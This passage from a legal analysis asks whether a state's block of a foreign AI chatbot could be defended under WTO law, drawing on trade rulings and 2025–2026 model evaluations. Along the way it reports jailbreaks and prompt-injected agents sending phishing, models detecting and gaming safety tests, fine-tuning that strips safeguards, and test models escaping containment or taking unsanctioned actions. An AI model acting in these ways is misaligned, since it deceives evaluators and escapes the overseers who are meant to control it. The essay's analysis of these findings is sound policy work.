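A government may reject an alternative that is merely theoretical, that it cannot adopt, or that would impose an undue burden, such as "prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties". China tried this argument in *China–Audiovisual*, and the ruling shows how much proof a government needs.

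China relied on state-owned importers to review the content of foreign publications. The United States proposed that the Chinese government do all the reviewing, before the publications cleared customs, and let anyone import them. China said that this would take "tremendous restructuring", with trained reviewers in many places, a new electronic system, and fast decisions on newspapers that would soon be out of date.

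The panel was not convinced, because Chinese officials already made the final decision on films, audiovisual products and electronic publications. The state owned all the importers, so it was not clear that having officials do the review would cost it more, and Chinese law already allowed the government to charge fees. China had supplied no estimate of the cost. At the appeal hearing, the WTO Appellate Body asked for evidence of technical difficulty, and China pointed to its own earlier submission and to a report on a state-owned importer's operations. That report described how the importer used the internet to review content more efficiently, and China could not explain why officials could not do the same.

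The Appellate Body held that every alternative involves some change, and that a government cannot reject one merely because it would cost more. It added that China did not have to adopt the American proposal. China had failed to justify its existing rules but remained free to choose how to replace them.

Country A would have trouble claiming that it cannot test chatbots, because its regulator has already sent this one 200 requests. It could also charge the company for further testing. A poorer country with no testing staff has a stronger argument. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* suggests that verification and certification could be too difficult and expensive for developing countries. But China's experience suggests that such a country should support its claim with figures, such as evaluators' salaries and the number of models they would have to examine each year.

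Lack of legal power is a less certain excuse. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in the jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings. If A's regulator also lacks that power, A would need a new law before it could order a company to fix anything. A panel might accept this as a reason for a block while parliament drafts the law, but it would be a poor reason for keeping the block for ten years.

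### Certificates for humane hunts

In *EC–Seal Products*, the complainants, Canada and Norway, proposed a less restrictive alternative. The EU would admit products from hunts that met animal welfare standards, with certificates and labels to identify them. The panel doubted that anyone could run such a scheme reliably, because seal hunts carry inherent welfare risks and inspectors cannot easily watch them. Lenient certification could also bring more products from inhumanely killed seals onto the market. The Appellate Body agreed that certification was not reasonably available.

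According to the WTO Appellate Body, the panel found that the EU's rules achieved a lower level of protection than the EU claimed to have aimed for, and said it would take this into account when it judged the alternative. For instance, European firms could still import seal products for processing and export. The EU won on this point anyway, so a government does not necessarily lose because its measure achieves less than its stated aim.

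The corresponding question for AI is whether a test can reliably distinguish acceptable assistants from unacceptable ones. B is in a stronger position than Canada was, because a regulator can send a chatbot the same requests every week, while seal hunts had to be monitored on the ice. A could answer that a model may behave differently outside the test or fail on requests that nobody thought to include, but it would need evidence for either claim.

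### What the alternative has to match

A may choose a very high level of protection, for example that no assistant should ever help with mass killing. B would then compare the alternative with what the block actually achieves.

In the earlier example with one million users, the block reduced harmful answers from 150,000 to 90,000 if some users gave up chatbots, and to 126,000 if nobody did. Suppose B's company instead kept all its users and added a filter. Without the filter, its assistant answers 15% of dangerous requests. Reducing that share to 9% would match the block in the first case, and reducing it to 12.6% would match the block in the second. If the filter reduced the share to 2%, there would be only 20,000 harmful answers.

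A fairly modest repair, such as a filter, could do as much good as closing the market. If the company applied the filter everywhere, it would also protect people from users who get around a block with a VPN, because it would work wherever the user appeared to be.

A's best reply is that these averages understate the risk from the most dangerous users. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent will rephrase the request until the filter misses it, and one success could kill thousands. This is a serious argument for a limit below 9%, but A could hardly insist on a limit close to zero while its domestic assistant, at 12%, stays on sale.

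### Europe's steps towards withdrawal

B can cite the European Union's AI Act as a real example of graduated action. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the Act. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) lists the Office's enforcement powers over these models among the rules that took effect in August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a model's provider to comply with its existing duties under the Act. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any of these requests, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", during which the provider can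 offer commitments.

B would cite the Act to show that requiring repairs before withdrawal is not "merely theoretical". It would do better to propose the repair itself, with a deadline and a test to confirm that it worked, than to propose a dialogue. A dialogue is a process with an uncertain outcome, much like the consultations that the Appellate Body refused to consider in the gambling dispute.

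The Act also supports B less than it might seem to, because the article does not require the Commission to try the milder requests first. The Commission can request withdrawal wherever it is "necessary and appropriate". And few companies would want to lose the whole European market, but a company might ignore a similar request from a country with a million users. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about how far companies will adapt to one market's rules. One view is that companies can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Another is that adapting a model for each market costs so much that companies will apply the EU's safety measures worldwide. A small state might benefit from a repair made for the EU even if it lacked the power to demand one.

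### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States acted faster and more crudely in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before providing either version to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

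According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to make it find weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers), which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

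Anthropic has an interest in presenting the flaw as minor, and it says several weaker models could do the same things. Its 99% figure covers only one technique, not dangerous requests in general. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such tricks.

The developer's own government issued the directive to restrict exports, and no trade tribunal has ruled on it. B could still cite it as evidence that a leading company can fix a specific fault in under three weeks, which makes an indefinite ban for a similar fault hard to defend. A could reply that the company fixed the fault only after losing its customers, and could present its own block as a suspension that will end once the fault is fixed.

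That reply would be more convincing if A avoided two weaknesses of the American action. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington acted without published criteria. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, records the company's statement that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A company can't fix a fault that nobody has described to it. The order was also far broader than it needed to be, because a rule about foreigners cut off Americans as well. A would have a similar problem if it barred only users under 16 and B's company could not tell who they were.

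### Eight measures short of a ban

B can choose from many alternatives. No tribunal has compared any of them with an AI ban, so the entries below are judgements about how each would probably work.

| Measure | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking particular functions | Refusals of harmless requests | Dangers the regulator can describe in advance | Requests that users disguise | Works on hosted copies; users can remove it from their own |
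| Age checks | Users' privacy | Most children on the official service | Adults, and children using a parent's account | Works only on hosted copies |
| Testing before release | Expert staff and delay | Faults the test looks for | Faults that appear only in use | Works before publication; misses later changes |
| Licence with conditions | A regulator able to enforce it | Faults the company can repair | Companies that never apply | Binds hosts, but not private users |
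| Liable local representative | Staff and insurance | Harm that money can repair | Mass killing, and harm nobody can trace | Works only if somebody distributes the model commercially |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Record-keeping and privacy | Repeated misuse and new faults | The first serious harm | Private use leaves no records |
| Warnings | Very little | People who might trust a false answer | People who want a harmful one | Copies may omit them |
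| Temporary suspension | Lost service while it lasts | A known fault awaiting repair | Users who evade the block | Cannot recall copies |

Blocking specific functions is B's most promising proposal for many harms. If A objects to sexual deepfakes, the company could stop the assistant from editing pictures of real people and leave its other functions available. This works less well for chemistry or computer security, where an expert's legitimate question can look the same as an attacker's. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and the June repair made them interrupt ordinary coding more often. A would have no reason to complain about these extra refusals and interruptions, since its own block stops every request.

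Age checks could address a concern about children, but they can conflict with other laws. Buza and Vaithyanathan report that in August 2026 the French Constitutional Council rejected a ban on social media for children under 15, finding the ban disproportionate and the age-verification rule short of safeguards for personal data. B could cite the finding on proportionality against A's much broader block. If A's constitution protected privacy similarly, A could cite the finding on personal data to argue that it could not adopt age checks, although a better-drafted law might solve the problem.

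Testing before release is more practical than it was a few years ago. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, within a week of its release in July 2026 and before its full weights were due to be published. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Its overall cyber score was rather uncertain because it rested on a single set of 41 tasks. A country without its own laboratory might rely on assessments like this one, but the institutes could only report their findings and could not stop the weights from being published.

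B should not propose that A trust the industry to test itself. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* expects panels to treat private certification as a complement to regulation at best, because governments may reasonably doubt standards written without much official oversight. The chapter takes the same view of companies that audit their own training data, but argues that such schemes would be more credible if companies ran them with regulators. Anthropic's promise after the June episode to give US officials early access to some models is a step toward that kind of cooperation, though it gives A no access.

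Even good testing misses harm that depends on how people set up a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test environment, and the models reached Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame how people contained the models more than the models' abilities, and a test of chat answers would not have revealed that risk.

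A licence could require several of these at once. For example, A might let B's assistant operate if the company adds a filter, passes a new test every six months and reports serious incidents. A could suspend the service if the company breaks these conditions. The EU already does something roughly similar without a licence. In August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines, which require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental well-being by the end of January 2027. ChatGPT remains available in the meantime.

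A local representative gives victims someone to sue and gives the regulator a contact. For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 83* treats a missing representative as a fault to correct within a set time. The authorities restrict or withdraw the system only if the fault persists. The threat of damages may make a company more careful about fraud or bad medical advice, but insurance cannot make up for the harm from a chemical attack.

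Monitoring suits harms that build up, such as an assistant that manipulates lonely users over many months. Schwab and colleagues found recurring gaps in how governments collect reports. Many reporting systems cannot combine small incidents that are serious only together, and companies may have no duty to report near misses. A could close those gaps, but it would still usually learn of a new danger after someone had encountered it. Warnings do even less against deliberate misuse, and a label saying that an assistant may explain how to make poison could attract people who want to make it.

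A temporary suspension restricts trade as much as a ban while it lasts. B would therefore need to propose a definite end to the suspension, such as after 30 days or when the assistant passes a published test.

The three rulings don't prevent B from combining these measures, and doing so would be sensible. Before A answers, it should check what it already requires. In the Brazilian tyre dispute, the Appellate Body regarded measures Brazil already had in place as complements to the import ban, not substitutes for it. So if A already collects incident reports, B gains little by proposing them.

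On the invented facts, A would probably struggle to reject a filter followed by a new test as an alternative to the block. A has the test, the company controls the assistant, and a fairly small improvement would give as much protection as the block. If the company was willing to add the filter, A would probably lose at this stage.

### When only a ban would do

Most of these alternatives depend on the company's cooperation. Suppose B's assistant gives working instructions for making a nerve agent, and its company refuses to add a filter, accept a test or apply for a licence. The company has no staff or property in A, and B's government will not intervene, so A cannot collect a fine. A's network operators cannot filter individual answers because the traffic is encrypted. If A also keeps domestic assistants with the same fault off the market, blocking the service may be the only way to get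 the protection it wants.

Even then, A does not need a permanent ban, because a block that ends when the company passes the test protects A just as well and restricts trade less. A should write that condition into the order from the start.

The case is also strong if the company is willing to repair the fault but nobody knows how, or if no test can show that a repair has worked. A repair that does not yet exist is "merely theoretical", and A would not have to wait for someone to invent it. But A would need to show that the known repairs do not fix this fault, and the Fable 5 episode shows that a company can sometimes find a working repair quickly.

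Open-weight models present A with a different difficulty, because a ban has little effect on someone running a private copy. Filters, age checks and licences have little effect on that person either, so B would find it hard to name an alternative that works. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because people could copy and share it at almost no cost. A could still block download sites and companies that host the model, and this might stop casual users. But even if B could not name a workable alternative, A could lose because the ban contributed too little to its aim.

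## What evidence of model risk a tribunal would demand

State A's defence depends on facts about State B's assistant, above all that it gives dangerous help and that no measure milder than a block would prevent this. The panel deciding whether A had proved these facts would probably be made up of trade specialists who know little about AI.

### How closely panels check the facts

Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs WTO disputes, requires a panel to make "an objective assessment of the matter before it", including the facts. The wording, quoted in full in *DSU Article 11 and Appellate Review* (2020), leaves open how far the panel should trust the defending government. Cai, a legal scholar, describes a range from deciding every question afresh to deferring completely, and notes that the choice has been especially controversial for health and safety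 rules. Cai argues that complete deference, on the model of American courts that deferred to government agencies, cannot work at the WTO. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over beef, the Appellate Body rejected both extremes, so a panel should neither repeat the government's investigation nor simply accept its results.

In the seal dispute, the WTO Appellate Body added that a panel may not make a finding that nothing in the record supports or apply a double standard of proof. A panel could not, for example, demand laboratory evidence from A and accept the company's word from B. Within those limits, the panel chooses which evidence to rely on. Norway complained that the seal panel had quoted a European Commission proposal at length on animal welfare but largely ignored what it said about Inuit livelihoods. The Appellate Body did not think this made the panel's assessment less objective. A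 should therefore put its best evidence before the panel, because a later complaint about how the panel weighed it would probably fail.

Panels can appoint experts, and a panel on AI almost certainly would, but the parties can challenge its choice. In a 2008 sequel to the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body found that the panel had treated the European Communities unfairly by consulting two scientists who had helped prepare the assessments the Europeans were criticising. Many AI safety experts have worked for a leading developer or received funding from one, so both governments would have reason to check the proposed experts for conflicts of interest.

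### Beef, apples, asbestos and seals

How much evidence WTO law requires depends on the rule at issue. The strictest rules are in the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant diseases. It does not cover chatbots, but it has produced the most detailed rulings on risk, and B's lawyers would certainly cite them. Under the agreement, governments must base their measures on science, and may exceed international standards if they have a scientific justification or an appropriate risk assessment (Jean Monnet Program teaching materials, 2025).

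In *EC–Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between the ban and a risk assessment. The Europeans had general studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer, but these did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist suggested that the meat might give cancer to about one woman in a million. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not studied that specific question. A would have the same gap in its evidence if it relied on a paper showing that language models in general can help with weapons, because such a paper does not examine B's assistant specifically.

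The Appellate Body also said that the relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die", which includes the risk that farmers will misuse the hormones. A could likewise count the risk that users will trick the assistant. But the Europeans lost on this point too, because they had not assessed how likely misuse was.

*Japan–Apples* (2003) concerned fire blight, a disease of fruit trees. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards that passed three inspections a year and had a 500-metre buffer zone. The evidence suggested that ripe, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to spread the disease. The panel found the rules clearly disproportionate to the risk, and the Appellate Body upheld that finding.

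A government can also weaken its case by ignoring its own experts. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, an article on a later dispute, describes national bans on genetically modified products that the European regulator had already found safe enough to approve. The complainants argued that such bans obviously had no basis in science, and won on this point. If A's testing institute had cleared the assistant and a minister then blocked it, B would need little other evidence to challenge the block.

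A more lenient standard applies to the general exception for health. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body held that France did not have to quantify the risk from asbestos and could rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. That ruling would help A if AI experts disagreed. But France could cite decades of research and a great many deaths, so the case does not show how little evidence would be enough.

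The public morals exception requires the least evidence of risk, since *EC–Seal Products* held that a government does not have to prove a risk to its morals. *The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014), a post on a trade law blog, accepts that a person's disgust at buying a seal pelt is less scientific than the cancer risk from asbestos. But it asks, if the defending government does not have to identify the exact moral standard or the risk, how a panel can judge whether a ban is necessary or how a foreign government can know what to change.

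### When a moral objection depends on a fact

Many moral objections include a factual claim that a panel can examine. Suppose people in country A believe that no machine should hear religious confessions. A would have to show that the assistant from country B does this, but would not need a study of whether anyone is worse off as a result. If A objects instead that the assistant helps poisoners, the objection applies only if the assistant does help them.

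The necessity test then requires more facts. A panel needs some idea of how often the assistant helps with poisonings, and whether its answers work, to judge how much a block contributes to preventing them. It also needs to know what a filter misses before it can reject a filter as an alternative. Even the seal panel needed facts about hunting methods, and a plea of public order depends on facts about the threat.

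A could try to avoid these questions by objecting more broadly, for instance to any assistant whose developer can't guarantee its behaviour. That objection is easier to prove, but it applies to every assistant on the market. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading systems for two years, and according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. A would have to block every assistant or admit that its real objection was narrower.

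No panel has decided how much scientific evidence a moral objection of this kind requires. The standard would most likely be close to the one in *EC–Asbestos*, requiring qualified and respected evidence about this assistant but no precise estimate of harm. A panel might review that evidence as the Appellate Body's 2008 hormones ruling describes. It would ask whether the evidence came from a qualified source, whether the reasoning was coherent and objective, and whether the results justified the measure, without deciding whether the regulator was right.

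### Acting before the evidence is complete

Many of the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so A may argue that it should not have to wait for them. When scientific evidence is insufficient, the SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally on the information it has, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Japan could not use this rule to defend its restrictions on imported apples. The Appellate Body said that the rule covers a lack of evidence, not uncertainty in general, and people had been studying fire blight for about 200 years.

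The general exceptions contain no precautionary rule, but international law might supply one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It argues that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists have reached no consensus on the probability. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. In *EC–Hormones*, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of law, and held that it did not override the duty to assess risks.

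Even a panel that accepted this argument could not treat it as evidence against B's assistant. Druzin and colleagues discuss a state's duty to regulate AI development. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a good reason to regulate the most capable systems, but it doesn't help a panel tell a dangerous chat assistant from a safe one. B would probably concede that preventing extinction is important but ask how blocking its assistant would help prevent it.

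A would have a stronger precautionary argument if it blocked the assistant for a few months while it ran better tests. Very new models may come closer to the situation the SPS rule covers, because nobody has had time to study them. If A ran no new tests for two years, it could no longer justify the block by citing a lack of evidence.

### What evidence exists

The most useful public examples of government testing come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting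 past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Testers also gave the models tasks in a simulated workplace and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the leading American models. Some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

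A gap of 94% to 8% is far too large to blame on chance, and a government would want to show a panel this kind of result. The later evaluations are less clear. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published results on capability and cost but none on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this model, from another Chinese company, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where the testers stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

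B could accurately describe GLM-5.2 as a model that refuses to help criminals, and A could as accurately describe it as one that helps anyone who leaves out the criminal purpose. A's order should therefore specify the behaviour it objects to, because B could easily contradict a general finding that the model is unsafe.

Developers publish their own test results in documents called system cards. An admission in a system card is strong evidence because the company had no reason to invent it, but favourable results need checking. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it closer to one released eight months earlier. Some companies don't report results that a tribunal could check, and CAISI notes that Z.ai reported none of its own on safeguards for GLM-5.2.

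Outside researchers can show how a safeguard fails. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, which gave its developer a specific fault to repair. Such a finding proves that a failure is possible, but it usually doesn't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

Records of real incidents are the most direct evidence of actual harm. A panel would probably trust UK AISI's account of unsanctioned actions by AI agents in its own cyber testing, since the institute was disclosing its own failure. But most incidents are never publicly recorded. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. B therefore could not infer much from the lack of recorded incidents involving its assistant.

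Expert reviews are good evidence that a type of risk is real, but weak evidence that a particular product poses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of independent experts, would help A explain to trade specialists why people worry about general-purpose AI. The World Internet Conference report might be harder for a Chinese complainant to dismiss, because its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as Western universities. It finds that criminal misuse of AI has already done real harm, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough.

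### How State B would attack the tests

B would first question who ran the tests. When the DeepSeek results came out, the US commerce secretary called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST says CAISI's job includes helping to advance American leadership in AI. A panel can still rely on an interested tester, but it has to assess the tester's credibility. It would help that CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results and that it has published findings favourable to Chinese companies, including that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. It would also help that UK AISI ran its own cyber tests on both models. State A would face the same suspicion if its regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted the domestic AI industry.

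Unequal test conditions could weaken A's case more. For the safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used the American models through online services, with the extra filters that their developers add, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without such filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the 2025 tests also used downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models. This method fairly tests what happens when a business runs an open-weight model itself and adds no protection, but not how the developer's own website behaves. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If A used those figures to justify blocking a Chinese company's website, it would be relying on tests of a different product.

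A model's behavior can also vary by language. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but with only 7% in English. Those figures are about censorship, but a safeguard could also vary by language, so a regulator should test an assistant in the languages local residents use.

Some models recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Either government could use this evidence. A would argue that the model behaves better in tests than in real life, so the tests understate the danger, while B would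 argue that the model helped only because it took the request for fiction. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds to the concern that testers cannot always see what a model is doing.

But a panel cannot treat the limits of testing as proof of danger. In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees warn that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That may be true, and it is a good reason to develop better tests. But as a legal argument it would justify banning any model that passed its tests, and a panel may not make findings without evidence.

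Models also change faster than tribunals work. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the September 2025 evaluation did not cover DeepSeek's newest release, V3.2. By the time a panel heard the case, B's company might have replaced the assistant several times. The tests need updating too. CAISI advises evaluators to adapt their attacks, because a system that resists known attacks may fail against new ones. Users can also change open-weight models themselves, though B could reply that this weakness isn't unique to open-weight models. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of two models, one open-weight and one closed, by training them on a few specially designed examples. The closed model, whose developer let customers train it further, needed only ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

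Finally, a bad answer in a test may not lead to harm. CAISI's biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had the model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. The result is evidence that the model could break into a small, badly protected network when someone tells it to and gives it initial access, but it does not show how many real networks are at risk.

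### Thirty answers against twenty-four

State A's own test is open to a simpler attack. B's assistant complied with 30 of 200 dangerous requests and the domestic one with 24, a difference of three percentage points. The standard formula for the uncertainty of that difference is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.034

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of almost seven points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +10. B's assistant could be anywhere from four points better than the domestic one to ten points worse. If the two were equally unsafe, nearly four in ten tests of this size would still show a gap of at least three points in either direction.

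If the percentages stayed the same, the regulator would need a larger test, with about 1,000 requests per assistant, for the interval to exclude zero. It would need about 2,000 requests per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

It could also learn more from the answers it already has. If it sent both assistants the same 200 requests and recorded each result, not just the totals, it can compare them one request at a time. Suppose both complied with 20 requests, B's assistant alone complied with another ten, and the domestic assistant alone with another four. The interval then narrows to about −1 to +7, which still includes zero. If instead B's assistant had also complied with all 24 requests that the domestic assistant complied with, the interval would be roughly +1 to +5, and A could fairly say that B's assistant did worse.

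The test is much better evidence that B's assistant is unsafe than that it is less safe than its competitor. The assistant's 15% result has an interval of about 10% to 20%, so if A's law set a limit of 2%, chance could not plausibly explain a result that far above it.

These intervals account only for chance. They are reliable only if the 200 requests fairly represent the dangerous requests people make and the regulator scored the answers correctly. Every answer also counts equally in the totals, so they would not show whether one assistant's answers were far more dangerous than the other's.

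### Access to the code

A regulator may want to inspect a model's internals as well as test its responses, but a trade agreement may limit what it can demand. The WTO agreements contain no specific rule on source code, the instructions that programmers write, but many newer trade agreements do. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using software from the other two countries. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar rule for mass-market software, but not for software used in critical infrastructure.

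The North American agreement and the CPTPP both leave room for safety rules. Under the North American agreement, a regulator or court may still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, provided the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP allows a government to require changes to source code so that the software complies with its laws. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom is the most helpful to an AI regulator, because it still allows demands for code under laws that protect the public safety of users online.

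A could therefore probably demand code while investigating a particular assistant, but might not be able to make every foreign developer hand over its code before entering the market. It is less clear whether these clauses cover a model's weights. Weights are numbers that training produces rather than instructions that someone writes, but a company could argue that they express an algorithm. If A blocked the company for refusing access, B might complain under the trade agreement instead of at the WTO.

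A can prove much of what it needs to without the code, because sending requests to an assistant requires only an account. Access matters more if A wants to switch off the filters to see what the underlying model can do, or to study the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. If a clause prevents A from requiring this access, A should still request it and keep the company's answer. A panel would more readily excuse a gap in the evidence if A had tried to fill it.

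### The file a careful regulator would keep

Before testing anything, the regulator should write down which harm it is looking for, which requests it will send, how it will score the answers and what result would lead to a block. It should apply the same plan to every assistant on its market. There is no binding international standard for such tests, but NIST notes that an international network of government testing bodies has published a list of key practices and open questions. Following that list, and explaining any departure from it, would make the plan harder to challenge.

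For each test, the file should include every request and answer, the exact version of the assistant, the date, the language, the settings, and whether the regulator used the company's own service or a downloaded copy. Specialists who do not know which company made the assistant should judge how dangerous each answer is, whether it works, and how it compares with what a person could find through a search engine in the same time. A could give the panel the most dangerous material confidentially.

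Another laboratory, preferably in a country with no competing product, should then repeat the test. Some of the new requests should look like ordinary conversations, so that the assistant is less likely to detect the test. The file should also include any different result from that laboratory and any expert's disagreement with the regulator. Under *EC–Asbestos*, a government may rely on a minority opinion, but a panel will be suspicious if it first learns of the majority opinion from B.

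The company should see the results before the block takes effect, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. Its reply may expose a mistake, and the regulator should test any fix it offers. The final order should explain why the remaining risk justifies a block and give a date for the next test. With the invented figures, a regulator following this procedure would probably have found the domestic assistant's 12% before signing the order, and could have acted on both assistants at once.

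## Whether foreign and domestic models are treated alike

Even if State A convinces a panel that its block was necessary, it must still satisfy the opening clause of the exception. Its main problem here is that it left the domestic assistant on sale.

### What the opening clause forbids

The clause forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade, to prevent governments from abusing the exceptions. The defending government must prove that its measure complies, which the WTO Appellate Body has called a "heavier task" than showing that an exception covers the measure.

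The panel first compares the countries concerned, looking only at conditions that matter to the measure's aim. In a dispute about seal welfare, for example, it matters how hunters kill the seals. If State A believes that conditions in State B differ in some relevant way, A has to prove it. The panel then looks at how A treats each country, both in the text of the measure and in practice. If the treatment differs, the panel asks why, and whether the reason fits the moral aim. In the seal dispute, the Appellate Body said that whether the reason fits the aim is one of the most important factors, though not the only one.

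B can complain that A favours its own company or one from a third country. A's reasons for doing so matter little under national treatment, but they are central to the public morals exception. A breach of national treatment therefore does not decide whether the exception applies, although the same facts may cause A to lose on both.

### Horse races

In *US–Gambling*, the United States argued that its laws did not discriminate because they banned remote betting by everyone. It did not also argue that any discrimination was justified. Antigua pointed to the Interstate Horseracing Act, whose text permits a betting business to accept bets from another US state, including by telephone or online, where the states involved allow them. The United States replied that this was a civil statute and could not repeal older criminal laws by implication. The panel was not persuaded, the WTO's Appellate Body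 let its finding stand, and the United States lost because it had not cleared up an ambiguity in its own law.

Antigua's complaint about enforcement was less successful. Antigua named four American companies that it said took remote bets without being prosecuted, and contrasted them with a convicted Antiguan operator who had modelled his business on one of them. The panel found the evidence inconclusive and ruled against the United States on this point. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because five cases showed little without evidence of how many suppliers there were, how prosecutors usually acted and why they had left some companies alone. Given this lack of evidence, the panel should have relied on the wording of the three criminal statutes, which did not distinguish between American and foreign suppliers.

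A neutral law would give A similar protection. If 20 assistants were on A's market and the regulator had so far tested only one, B could not prove discrimination just by showing that the one tested was foreign. But A's regulator has tested the domestic assistant, knows that it complied with 12% of dangerous requests, and has done nothing about it. The regulator's order also names a single foreign company, so A cannot rely on neutral wording. A should at least avoid the American mistake by arguing both that it does not discriminate and that any discrimination is justified.

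### Inuit hunts and Greenland

The European Union had a more sympathetic reason for treating countries differently. It exempted Inuit and other indigenous hunts from its seal ban to limit the harm to communities that depend on them. But it did not dispute that the exemption's conditions were unrelated to seal welfare, and the panel had found that these hunts could cause the same suffering that troubled the European public. The WTO Appellate Body held that the EU had not reconciled the exemption with the ban's aim, and in particular had not explained why protecting Inuit livelihoods prevented it from doing more for the welfare of seals in Inuit hunts.

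The exemption was also vague. Hunts had to contribute to a community's "subsistence", and the community had to use at least part of the products. At the hearing, the EU could not say whether the second condition applied to each seal, each hunt or a whole season's catch. The bodies that certified the products had wide discretion, so the Appellate Body worried that products from commercial hunts could enter the EU as products of indigenous hunts.

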